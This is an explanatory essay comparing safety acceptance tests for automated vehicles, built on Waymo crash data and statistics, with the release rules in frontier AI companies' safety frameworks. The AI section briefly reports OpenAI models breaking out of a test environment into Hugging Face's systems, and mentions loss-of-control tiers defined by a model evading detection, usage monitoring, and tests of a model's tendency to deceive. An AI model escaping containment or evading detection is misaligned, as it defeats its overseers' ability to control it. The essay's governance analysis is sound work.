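In 2017 a German government ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules. One of them allows the state to license automated systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which the commission called a positive balance of risks. This is a strict baseline test with human driving as the baseline. The commission did not think the test was enough by itself. Its other rules forbid choosing victims by personal features such as age, or sacrificing people who had no part in creating the risk.

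The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses two baselines. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make roads safer than they would be without such vehicles. A fleet could meet the first aim and miss the second if cheap rides put many more cars on the road. It could also make roads safer while driving worse than a careful human, if it mostly replaced bad drivers.

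Many other rules require an "absence of unreasonable risk", which looks like a threshold test, but the two standards described here set no numerical limit. Koopman and Widen (2024) trace the phrase through the industry's main standards in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in vehicles, defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, leaves the acceptable level to whoever writes the safety case.

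Two regulations define the phrase by comparison instead. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves but may hand control back to a person, and EU Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated ones. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that neither text defines risk or safety. Both treat a risk as unreasonable if it is higher than the risk from a manual vehicle driven competently and carefully. T is then the risk from a competent and careful driver, so the threshold test becomes a baseline test.

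The EU regulation also suggests a fixed limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. This figure is indicative, and a manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that its system poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services. The limit comes from accident data on buses, coaches, lorries and cars in the EU, so it too started as a baseline. Unlike a comparison with careful drivers, it does not become stricter if human drivers improve.

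### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules contain both tests, requiring a system to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

Countries voted on identical rules under two agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement, including the EU countries, Japan and the UK, let manufacturers sell a vehicle made in one member country in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China voted under a 1998 agreement that has no such mutual recognition. A UN official expects the rules to enter into force in January 2027 (The Korea Herald, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

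The rules contain few pass marks. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) summarises the negotiations and explains that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, safety case and monitoring of vehicles in use than on strict tests. Manufacturers also partly define what counts as a careful driver. Shortly before the vote, the UK proposed guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the concept, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could model a reference driver or describe how a good driver behaves.

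The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, that it was concerned about the careful-driver requirement and wanted requirements that can be assessed and verified. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer group, wanted regulators to evaluate the system as a driver and hold it to enforceable standards. Both requests are reasonable, because two manufacturers could meet the careful-driver requirement by comparing their cars with different imaginary drivers.

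A reference driver can also be too lenient. If a child steps into the road 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 miles per hour, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard will still hit the child at about 21 miles per hour. An automated car that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops after 17 metres. If the standard covers only reactions, an automated car that hits the child at 21 miles per hour still passes, because the reference driver would have done the same. But a careful driver who had noticed children on the pavement would already have slowed down.

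### Average, sober and careful drivers

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Its safety page compares their crash rate with that of everyone who drives in the same areas, including people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo reasonably argues that this comparison measures its effect on the status quo. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be stricter, but nobody records how far such drivers travel, so nobody can calculate their crash rate directly.

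Whether the baseline is all drivers or only sober ones could decide whether a car passes. If drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles and have 20% of the serious crashes, everyone else has 80% of the crashes over 98% of the miles, a rate of 0.80/0.98, or 82% of the average. An automated car with 10% fewer serious crashes per mile than the average driver would pass a strict baseline test against all drivers, but it would have about 10% more than a sober driver.

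Waymo has approached the stricter baseline through simulation. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated their system in place of the drivers involved. The system avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is better evidence about how the system handles known kinds of crash than about mistakes that only an automated car would make.

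The age of the human's car matters too. Critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say that comparing new, sensor-laden vehicles with an average fleet mainly proves that automatic braking works. Insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises, go some way towards answering them:

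| Human baseline | Reduction in property damage claims | Reduction in injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All drivers | 88% | 92% |
| Drivers of the newest cars | 86% | 90% |

By these figures, the newest cars had about a seventh fewer property claims and a fifth fewer injury claims than the average car. This difference hardly affects the result for Waymo, but a system only 10% better than average would fail a comparison with new cars.

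The human baseline depends on whether analysts count crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, in 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A taxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the rate for crashed vehicles. Using the crash rate instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

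### Testing for deaths that have not happened

Deaths are so rare that a fleet can drive a long way without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the fleet's death rate. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). That chance is 5% when λn = 2.996, so after n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 3/n.

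Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) report in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles without a fatal crash from 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. The researchers work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

1. The upper limit for Waymo is 3/50 million, or 6 fatal crashes per 100 million miles.
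2. This is almost three times the human rate, so the record cannot show that the cars are less deadly.
3. To bring the upper limit down to the human rate, Waymo would need 3/(2.2 per 100 million), or about 136 million miles without a fatal crash.

The amount of driving without a death needed to show that automated cars are safe enough depends on the baseline or limit used. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, used the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and calculated that it would take 275 million miles. Showing that the cars meet the EU's indicative limit would take 30 million hours.

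Measuring a fleet's death rate takes much longer than ruling out a high one. An estimate accurate to within 20%, with 95% confidence, requires about (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the national rate, a fleet would drive 8.8 billion miles before that many people died.

Each fatal crash also increases the number of miles a fleet must drive to show that it is no worse than human drivers. At the human rate from the IIHS study, a fleet needs about 215 million miles with one fatal crash and about 285 million with two. Waymo had driven 271.3 million by June 2026. The Los Angeles Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) describes two earlier fatal crashes involving Waymo cars, in San Francisco and Arizona, and a third in Dallas in August 2026. Waymo did not appear to be at fault in any of them. If the first two were the only fatal crashes in those 271.3 million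 miles, Waymo was still slightly short of the distance it needed. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to test for deaths and does not report them separately.

### Comparing two crash rates

Less serious crashes are common enough to compare now, but companies and human drivers report them differently. Until June 2025, US rules required companies to report almost any physical contact, while human drivers often don't report minor damage such as a scraped bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered yes or maybe for only 22%.

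That left 64 crashes for Waymo's driverless cars, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 900,509, or 4.06 per million. The calculation has three steps:

1. Divide the rates: 1.28/4.06 = 0.315, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.
2. Find the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio, which depends on the two counts: √(1/64 + 1/900,509) = 0.125.
3. Multiply and divide the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.125), which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.40.

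The whole interval is below 1, so the cars pass a strict baseline test on reportable crashes. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the figure of 64, and more data on human drivers would not reduce it.

The same method gives imprecise estimates when there are few crashes. Waymo's cars had three reportable crashes with cyclists, which gives a ratio of 1.19 and an interval from 0.38 to 3.69. The cars could have been much safer for cyclists than human drivers, or much more dangerous. In Austin, their overall crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

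Judging reports by reading them is subjective, though the researchers counted every "maybe" against the cars. The study also covers only one company. Its competitor Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, which it stopped in 2023, but it did not publish enough mileage data for a comparison.

### Waymo's results to June 2026

Waymo's own figures are newer and cover more than five times as many miles. The company counts its crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA and publishes the data so that others can repeat the analysis. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It found that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that human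 drivers would have had over the same distance.

Crashes have increased as the fleet has grown. Waymo reported 69 in Los Angeles County in 2024 and 219 in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times, but more than 80% of this year's crashes caused no apparent injury.

The reduction in injury crashes varies greatly by type:

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
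| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Front-to-rear crashes fell least, probably because an automated car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles at a rate 91% below that of human drivers. Other vehicles rear-ended them at a rate 40% lower, though the uncertainty interval for that figure just includes no difference. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) looks at the mix of crash types across all companies that report to NHTSA. This method does not require mileage data, but it cannot show whether crashes have become rarer.

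The human baseline is the least certain part of these comparisons. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS found 1.27. Waymo estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Adding them raises the police figure by almost half. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo's cars spend more time in its densest parts, where crash rates are higher.

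A harsh check is to compare Waymo's own injury rate with the lower human rates from the IIHS study:

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human rate used by Waymo | Human rate in the IIHS study | Reduction, Waymo's baseline | Reduction, IIHS baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 | 71% | 58% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 | 90% | 47% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 | 65% | 50% |
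| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 | 84% | 63% |

This check is unfair to Waymo because it counts every alleged injury in Waymo's crashes but only police-recorded injuries in human drivers' crashes. The data also cover different years. Even so, Waymo's cars have about half as many injury crashes as human drivers, or fewer. It seems safe to conclude that they injure fewer people per mile on city streets, but the exact percentage is uncertain.

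Part of the advantage is due to empty cars, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside who could get hurt. Waymo replies that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%.

The results also describe past software. Waymo pools miles from many versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, so a new version could be worse for some time before the pooled results showed it. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough beforehand, using not these figures but a safety case whose main goal is the absence of unreasonable risk. The crash data can then confirm or undermine that decision.

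### What a better average can hide

Koopman and Widen argue that reducing total harm is not enough to make an automated car acceptably safe, because the total can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 40 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 100 to 70, so the cars have a positive risk balance, but pedestrian deaths rise by 50%. Waymo's crash data show no such shift of risk to pedestrians as a group, since injury crashes involving them fell by 93%. A regulator would still need separate figures for each group from every company.

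Crash statistics miss some harms that robotaxis can cause, such as a death from delaying an ambulance. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, for example by stopping in the way. Nobody could show that these delays had injured anyone. Eleven of the incidents happened around the Tenderloin, a small and poor district, so the risk was unevenly spread.

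Human driving may be the wrong baseline for passengers who would otherwise have taken a bus. Waymo compares each mile with a mile of human driving, but Koopman and Widen note that mass transit is much safer than driving. A robotaxi can be safer than the average car and still put a former bus passenger in more danger. If robotaxis take enough passengers from buses, they may also reduce funding for the bus service.

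Koopman and Widen's other main concern is negligence. A driver who passes a stopped school bus cannot excuse it by citing years without a crash, and Koopman and Widen see no reason to judge a company's software only by its average performance. In Austin, the school district documented 19 violations by Waymo's cars near school buses, including one while a student was crossing the street. NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the known violations came after Waymo finished installing a software fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March.

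The same month, California ordered the company off its freeways after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). NHTSA has not historically considered a vehicle's overall balance of risk when it looks for defects. Regulators can therefore act against one dangerous behaviour even if the fleet is safer on average than human drivers.

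The objection is strongest when the company can correct the behaviour without withdrawing the cars. If it cannot, a ban sends passengers back to human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses and cause more injuries per mile.

### The cost of waiting

The best-known case against waiting for much safer cars is RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), in which Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled US road deaths under hundreds of sets of assumptions. They compared releasing automated cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in the long run under every set of assumptions, in some cases over half a million more. Waymo cites this work to explain why it does not wait for perfect technology.

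The result depends on early release not slowing later improvement. Suppose a country has 10,000 road deaths a year and automated cars could replace a tenth of its driving. Cars that are 10% safer than human drivers would save 100 lives a year, and cars that are 75% safer, available in five years, would save 750 a year. Releasing the first cars now saves 500 lives before the better ones arrive. But if a scandal over the early cars delays the better ones by a year, 650 more people die because of the delay. That is more than the 500 saved, so waiting would have been better.

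Such a delay is quite plausible. Teoh and colleagues point out that two well-known crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down two companies' programmes. An Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a Cruise car later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

Early release can also save lives overall while endangering some of the people who switch. In the drunk-driving example above, a car 10% safer than average would protect a drunk driver and everyone near him, but it would increase a sober driver's risk by about a tenth. The sober driver could reasonably complain if the company sold her the car as safer than a human.

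### How much safer people want the cars to be

People seem to want a much larger improvement than 10%. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people whether they found different levels of traffic risk acceptable, in scenarios about either self-driving or human-driven vehicles. For the same share of people to accept both, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe. Half of the respondents wanted a risk about a hundred times lower than the current traffic risk.

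One reason may be that people compare the car with themselves. In a US survey published in 2021, Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found that most people thought they drove better than average, which made a car only somewhat safer than average seem less safe than their own driving. Many of them must be wrong about their own driving, so their answers are a poor guide to how safe a car has to be to protect them, though a better guide to whether people will ride in one.

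By Waymo's own baseline, its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which makes them between five and six times as safe by that measure. If the same ratio held for deaths, they would meet the demand that automated cars be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Against the San Francisco baseline from the IIHS study, Waymo's cars in that city would be only about twice as safe and would not meet it.

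## Acceptance rules in frontier AI companies' frameworks

Frontier AI developers worry mostly about disasters that have never happened, so they have nothing like the millions of recorded crashes that carmakers can compare their systems with. Instead, they write safety frameworks, which are policies on when a model is too dangerous to release or train further. These frameworks usually combine the two tests. Developers use a comparison with a baseline to help decide which models need extra safeguards, and a limit on residual risk to decide whether those safeguards are good enough.

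### A capability trigger, then a judgement

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes the procedure that the Forum's members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had in common in June 2025.

1. The developer chooses an "enabling capability threshold" as its trigger for extra safeguards. One of Meta's examples is PhD-level proficiency in biology.
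2. It tests whether the model has that ability.
3. If so, it adds safeguards and judges whether the residual risk is low enough for release or further training.

Let C be the model's measured capability and C* the trigger. The rule is then:

- If C < C*, the developer may release the model with ordinary safeguards.
- If C ≥ C*, the developer may release it only if R1 ≤ T.

A company doesn't have to estimate R1 for a model below the trigger. This saves work on harmless models and lets the company prepare for dangers that don't exist yet. But if the company sets C* too high, a dangerous model can reach the public without anyone having judged its residual risk.

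The companies describe the trigger in much more detail than the limit. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and Amazon's must "appropriately mitigate" it. Microsoft checks whether its measures "effectively reduce potential harms", which is weaker, because a measure can reduce a harm greatly and still leave too much of it. None of these phrases contains a number. Koessler and colleagues advised companies to choose a limit on harm first and derive the capability threshold from it, but readers can't tell from these rules what limit the capability thresholds are meant to enforce.

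### Dated and undated baselines

The trigger often includes a baseline. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May to explain how the company meets laws in California and the EU, sorts models into tiers for each hazard. A model enters the second tier for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices (people with a basic technical background in the subject) "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

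The year 2021 predates ChatGPT, so the baseline doesn't include help from other chatbots. But it is hard to recreate, because volunteers who search the web today find papers, videos and AI-written summaries that didn't exist in 2021. If these help them do better than volunteers would have done in 2021, the measured uplift will be too small.

OpenAI uses other comparisons for other hazards. Its lowest tier for cyberattacks covers help equivalent to "publicly available resources", without specifying a date for the comparison. For loss of control, the second tier begins when a model does complex, sustained work about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection. OpenAI has not settled on tiers for harmful manipulation, such as election interference, and has published no trigger for it. It thinks monitoring after release may deal with this hazard better than tests beforehand.

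The table shows the baselines of six companies. Those of Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta are as the Forum described them in June 2025.

| Company | What it compares a model with | Type of baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for biological and chemical weapons | Tools available in 2021 | Fixed |
| Anthropic, before counting safeguards | The situation in 2023 | Fixed |
| Microsoft | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Moving |
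| Amazon | Other public research and existing tools | Moving |
| Meta | Existing tools and resources, including other frontier models | Moving |
| DeepSeek | The strongest open-weight models and the strongest models overall | Moving |

Suppose 10 out of 100 novices can complete a harmless practice task with the tools of 2021, 30 can do it with an open-weight model that anyone can already download, and 36 can do it with a company's new model. If the company compares its model with the 2021 tools, the number who succeed more than triples, which would probably trigger extra safeguards. The increase over the open-weight model is six people, which might not trigger them.

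Meta's rule is the narrowest, because it covers only "net new" outcomes, which people could not achieve before even with other companies' frontier models. Read literally, it would not cover a model that made an attack ten times cheaper if somebody could already have carried out that attack. A cheaper attack may well be more dangerous than a new one, since more people could afford it.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it may put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals proceed with weaker safeguards. It also doesn't reflect changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI. A moving baseline reflects those changes but can let risk rise gradually.

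A company can combine a fixed baseline with an acceptance standard that can change. In 2025 Anthropic assessed a model's dangers against a 2023 baseline to decide whether the model had crossed a threshold that triggered safeguards. But it could reconsider the safeguards it required if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

### What OpenAI and Google do about residual risk

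OpenAI's framework requires further safeguards before deployment if a model's residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", and does not specify those levels. Its definition of severe harm includes the casualty and damage figures from California's law, but those figures do not limit how likely an incident may be.

OpenAI's framework is more specific about uncertainty. The company treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may find better ways to get results from the model after release, and it adds safety margins. In some cases, OpenAI has treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out.

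Under OpenAI's older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

As a result, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company also began to monitor all use of Astra with software tools, and estimated that this added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. These measures were partly a response to a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI's models had broken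 out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so it is hard to know how much the threshold would have achieved alone. Still, a threshold that applies when evidence is inconclusive is much stricter than one that requires proof of danger.

People inside OpenAI make the final judgement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, assesses residual risk and advises management on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

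OpenAI also wants a written safety argument before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

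Google DeepMind's triggers are "critical capability levels", and it applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. An update to its framework said that its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability" (Google DeepMind, 2025). The company must therefore decide whether the risk is acceptable, rather than assume that a model with the listed safeguards is safe. Version 3.1, of April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" in certain fields. The version the Forum examined also allowed a comparison with other models. Google could adjust its security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than widely available ones, provided that those had not demonstrably contributed to severe harm.

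### DeepSeek's tiers and red lines

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes the weights of its models, released a summary of its policy on systemic risk on 3 December 2026. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.

DeepSeek assesses a release of weights separately from access through its website or programming interface. Once it has published the weights, it has less control over how people use the model, and the filters on its own servers do not come with the download. It therefore tests every model that it intends to publish without those filters. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three tiers, which DeepSeek applies to each hazard:

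| Tier | The model's ability in that field | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety tests |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Analyse the risk against red lines, add safeguards and get approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Show an adequate, documented margin between residual risk and the red line |

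DeepSeek's tiers are based on a comparison with other developers' models, and its red lines set a limit. For the most capable models, its rule has the same form as the EU Code of Practice's, R1 + m ≤ T, where m is the safety margin. If the residual risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek may suspend the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

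DeepSeek also tests what a model tends to do. A model that can deceive people but shows no inclination to do so poses a different risk from one that deceives them readily. This distinction is sensible for a service that DeepSeek controls, but it is less reassuring for published weights, because someone who downloads a model can retrain it and change its inclinations.

Under this comparison, if another company has published a dangerous model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek counts as L1 and needs no red-line analysis, even though it may also be dangerous. A model can also drop from L2 to L1 without changing if a rival publishes a stronger one.

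The red lines are hard to assess from outside. According to a Bulgarian news report, *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, DeepSeek says they rest mainly on expert judgement and an emerging international discussion. An ethics committee of at least seven people must approve the publication of any L2 or L3 model. Its members come from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, product and other teams, and it invites outside experts when it sees a need.

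The policy is nevertheless a change for Chinese developers. The same Bulgarian report cites an October 2026 analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of them, or about 31 models.

### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic (2023) was the first company to release a framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy. The first version set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. It described the policy as a commitment to keep risks "below acceptable levels", which is a threshold test on absolute risk.

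The commitment always had an exception, which in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cases where another developer was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the implied commitment to pause. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, that the policy now separates two kinds of safeguard. Anthropic will keep the first kind whatever its competitors do. These include its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. It recommends the second kind to the whole industry, and will adopt them itself if other companies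 do or if it has a clear lead. Protection against theft by governments moved from the first kind to the second.

One recommendation for the industry is that developers of sufficiently capable models provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. This is a baseline test with a margin, since "significantly" allows some increase in risk. The word could refer to a large proportional increase or a large absolute one. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 1% to 1.1%, the increase is only a tenth of the existing risk, but if the catastrophe would kill everyone, it amounts to eight million expected deaths a year.

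One of Anthropic's two main reasons for the change is that total risk depends on every frontier developer. Suppose other companies' models create a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe, Anthropic's next model would raise it to 1.1%, and the most that society should accept is 0.5%. A limit on total risk forbids the release, but holding the model back still leaves a risk of 1%. Anthropic argues that holding back could even increase the risk, because less responsible companies would take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. In that case, the risk without the new model might be 1.2%, so releasing it at 1.1% would pass even a strict baseline test.

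The argument is coherent, but Anthropic has to estimate how dangerous the world would be without its own model, and it has an obvious interest in the answer.

The other reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to notice danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold would oblige it to add costly safeguards or even pause. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, which was one of the thresholds. But it added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

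Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with one that a model crosses if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. This is another fixed baseline, but for the speed of research instead of risk. A later revision clarified that the threshold refers to overall progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to cross it. Anthropic also no longer commits to making a case that it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels, which the old policy would have required once a model crossed the lower threshold.

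### Extra approvals, and GovAI's assessment

Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report estimates the overall risk and the marginal risk, and explains why the company decided to continue. If that decision rests partly on marginal risk, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The Trust has no financial stake in Anthropic and helps choose its directors. Version 3.2 of the company's framework, in April 2026, also gave the Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.

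This makes the baseline test procedurally harder to use than the threshold test, which seems right because comparisons with competitors are easier to abuse. However, the board and the Trust are part of Anthropic's governance, and the company could still go ahead after reporting that the overall risk was unacceptable.

Williams and Freund were negative about the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. Under the old policy, releasing such a model would have attracted heavy public scrutiny, and a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. If Anthropic instead admits to excessive risk in a report while defending the release, the effect will not be the same. They also expect other companies to use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and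 point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals and mostly judges its own progress.

They see advantages in the change, partly because they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused. If it had kept the old commitment and then used the exception, it would have had a reason to argue that each increase in risk was small, even when it wasn't. They prefer a company that is honest about its constraints. They also welcome reports that cover models used only inside the company, and a new promise to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards where the cost is comparable. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

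They are probably right that an honest policy is better than a commitment Anthropic would have broken. But the company could have been just as honest while promising more. Williams and Freund suggest it could have committed to a minimum investment in its safety goals, or required board approval for every model above a certain capability level. Neither promise would depend on what competitors do.

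Anthropic has revised the policy several times since, releasing version 3.3 in May 2026. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Liu reports that Anthropic has used this freedom to postpone the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for safety reasons. Pausing is now the company's choice, whereas in the 2023 policy it publicly committed to pausing if its safeguards fell behind.

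### How researchers measure uplift

Several of the triggers depend on how much a model helps people, and the most direct way to measure this is an experiment modelled on drug trials.

1. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they are worried about, usually novices, and divide them into two groups, ideally at random.
2. Both groups get the same task and the same time. The control group can use the internet, and the other group can also use the AI model. Developers often remove the model's safeguards, to learn what it could do for someone who got around them.
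3. Graders score the results, preferably without knowing who had the model.
4. The researchers compare the average scores or success rates.

If S0 is the control group's result and S1 the result with the model, the uplift ratio is:

U = S1 / S0

Nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so researchers use written plans, questions or harmless laboratory work as substitutes.

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, the report Anthropic publishes with each release, the control group scored 25% on average, people with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (an uplift ratio of about 1.7), and people with Opus 4 scored 63% (about 2.5). Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, so it released the model with them.

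*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a broader study with eight sets of questions and problems. Participants had up to 13 hours for some sets. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert results, novices with models did better than the experts. The models often scored higher alone than with a novice, which suggests that the participants did not get the most out of them.

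Results from a real laboratory are much less dramatic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The core tasks were completed by 5.2% of those with language models (about four people) and 6.6% of those with the internet alone (about five). People with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%. Pooling the tasks gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

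The laboratory trial is the best evidence of the three about what novices can physically do, but it is weak evidence that models don't help. So few people finished that a trial of this size would probably miss even a doubling of the success rate. It also tested models from mid-2025, and current models are far more capable. The gap between the two 2026 studies still suggests that performance on biology questions is a poor predictor of performance in the lab.

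The control groups in these trials had the internet as it was at the time, so the results compare each model with a present-day world without AI assistance. None of the trials used the tools of 2021 as its baseline.

### Why an uplift ratio is not a probability of harm

A ratio leaves out the starting point. Suppose 100 groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and compare two invented models:

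| | Chance of success without the model | Chance with the model | Uplift ratio | Extra expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in a million | 5 in a million | 5 | 4 |
| Model B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 50,000 |

Model A has the higher ratio, but Model B does far more damage. A company that set one limit on uplift for all hazards would restrict the less harmful model.

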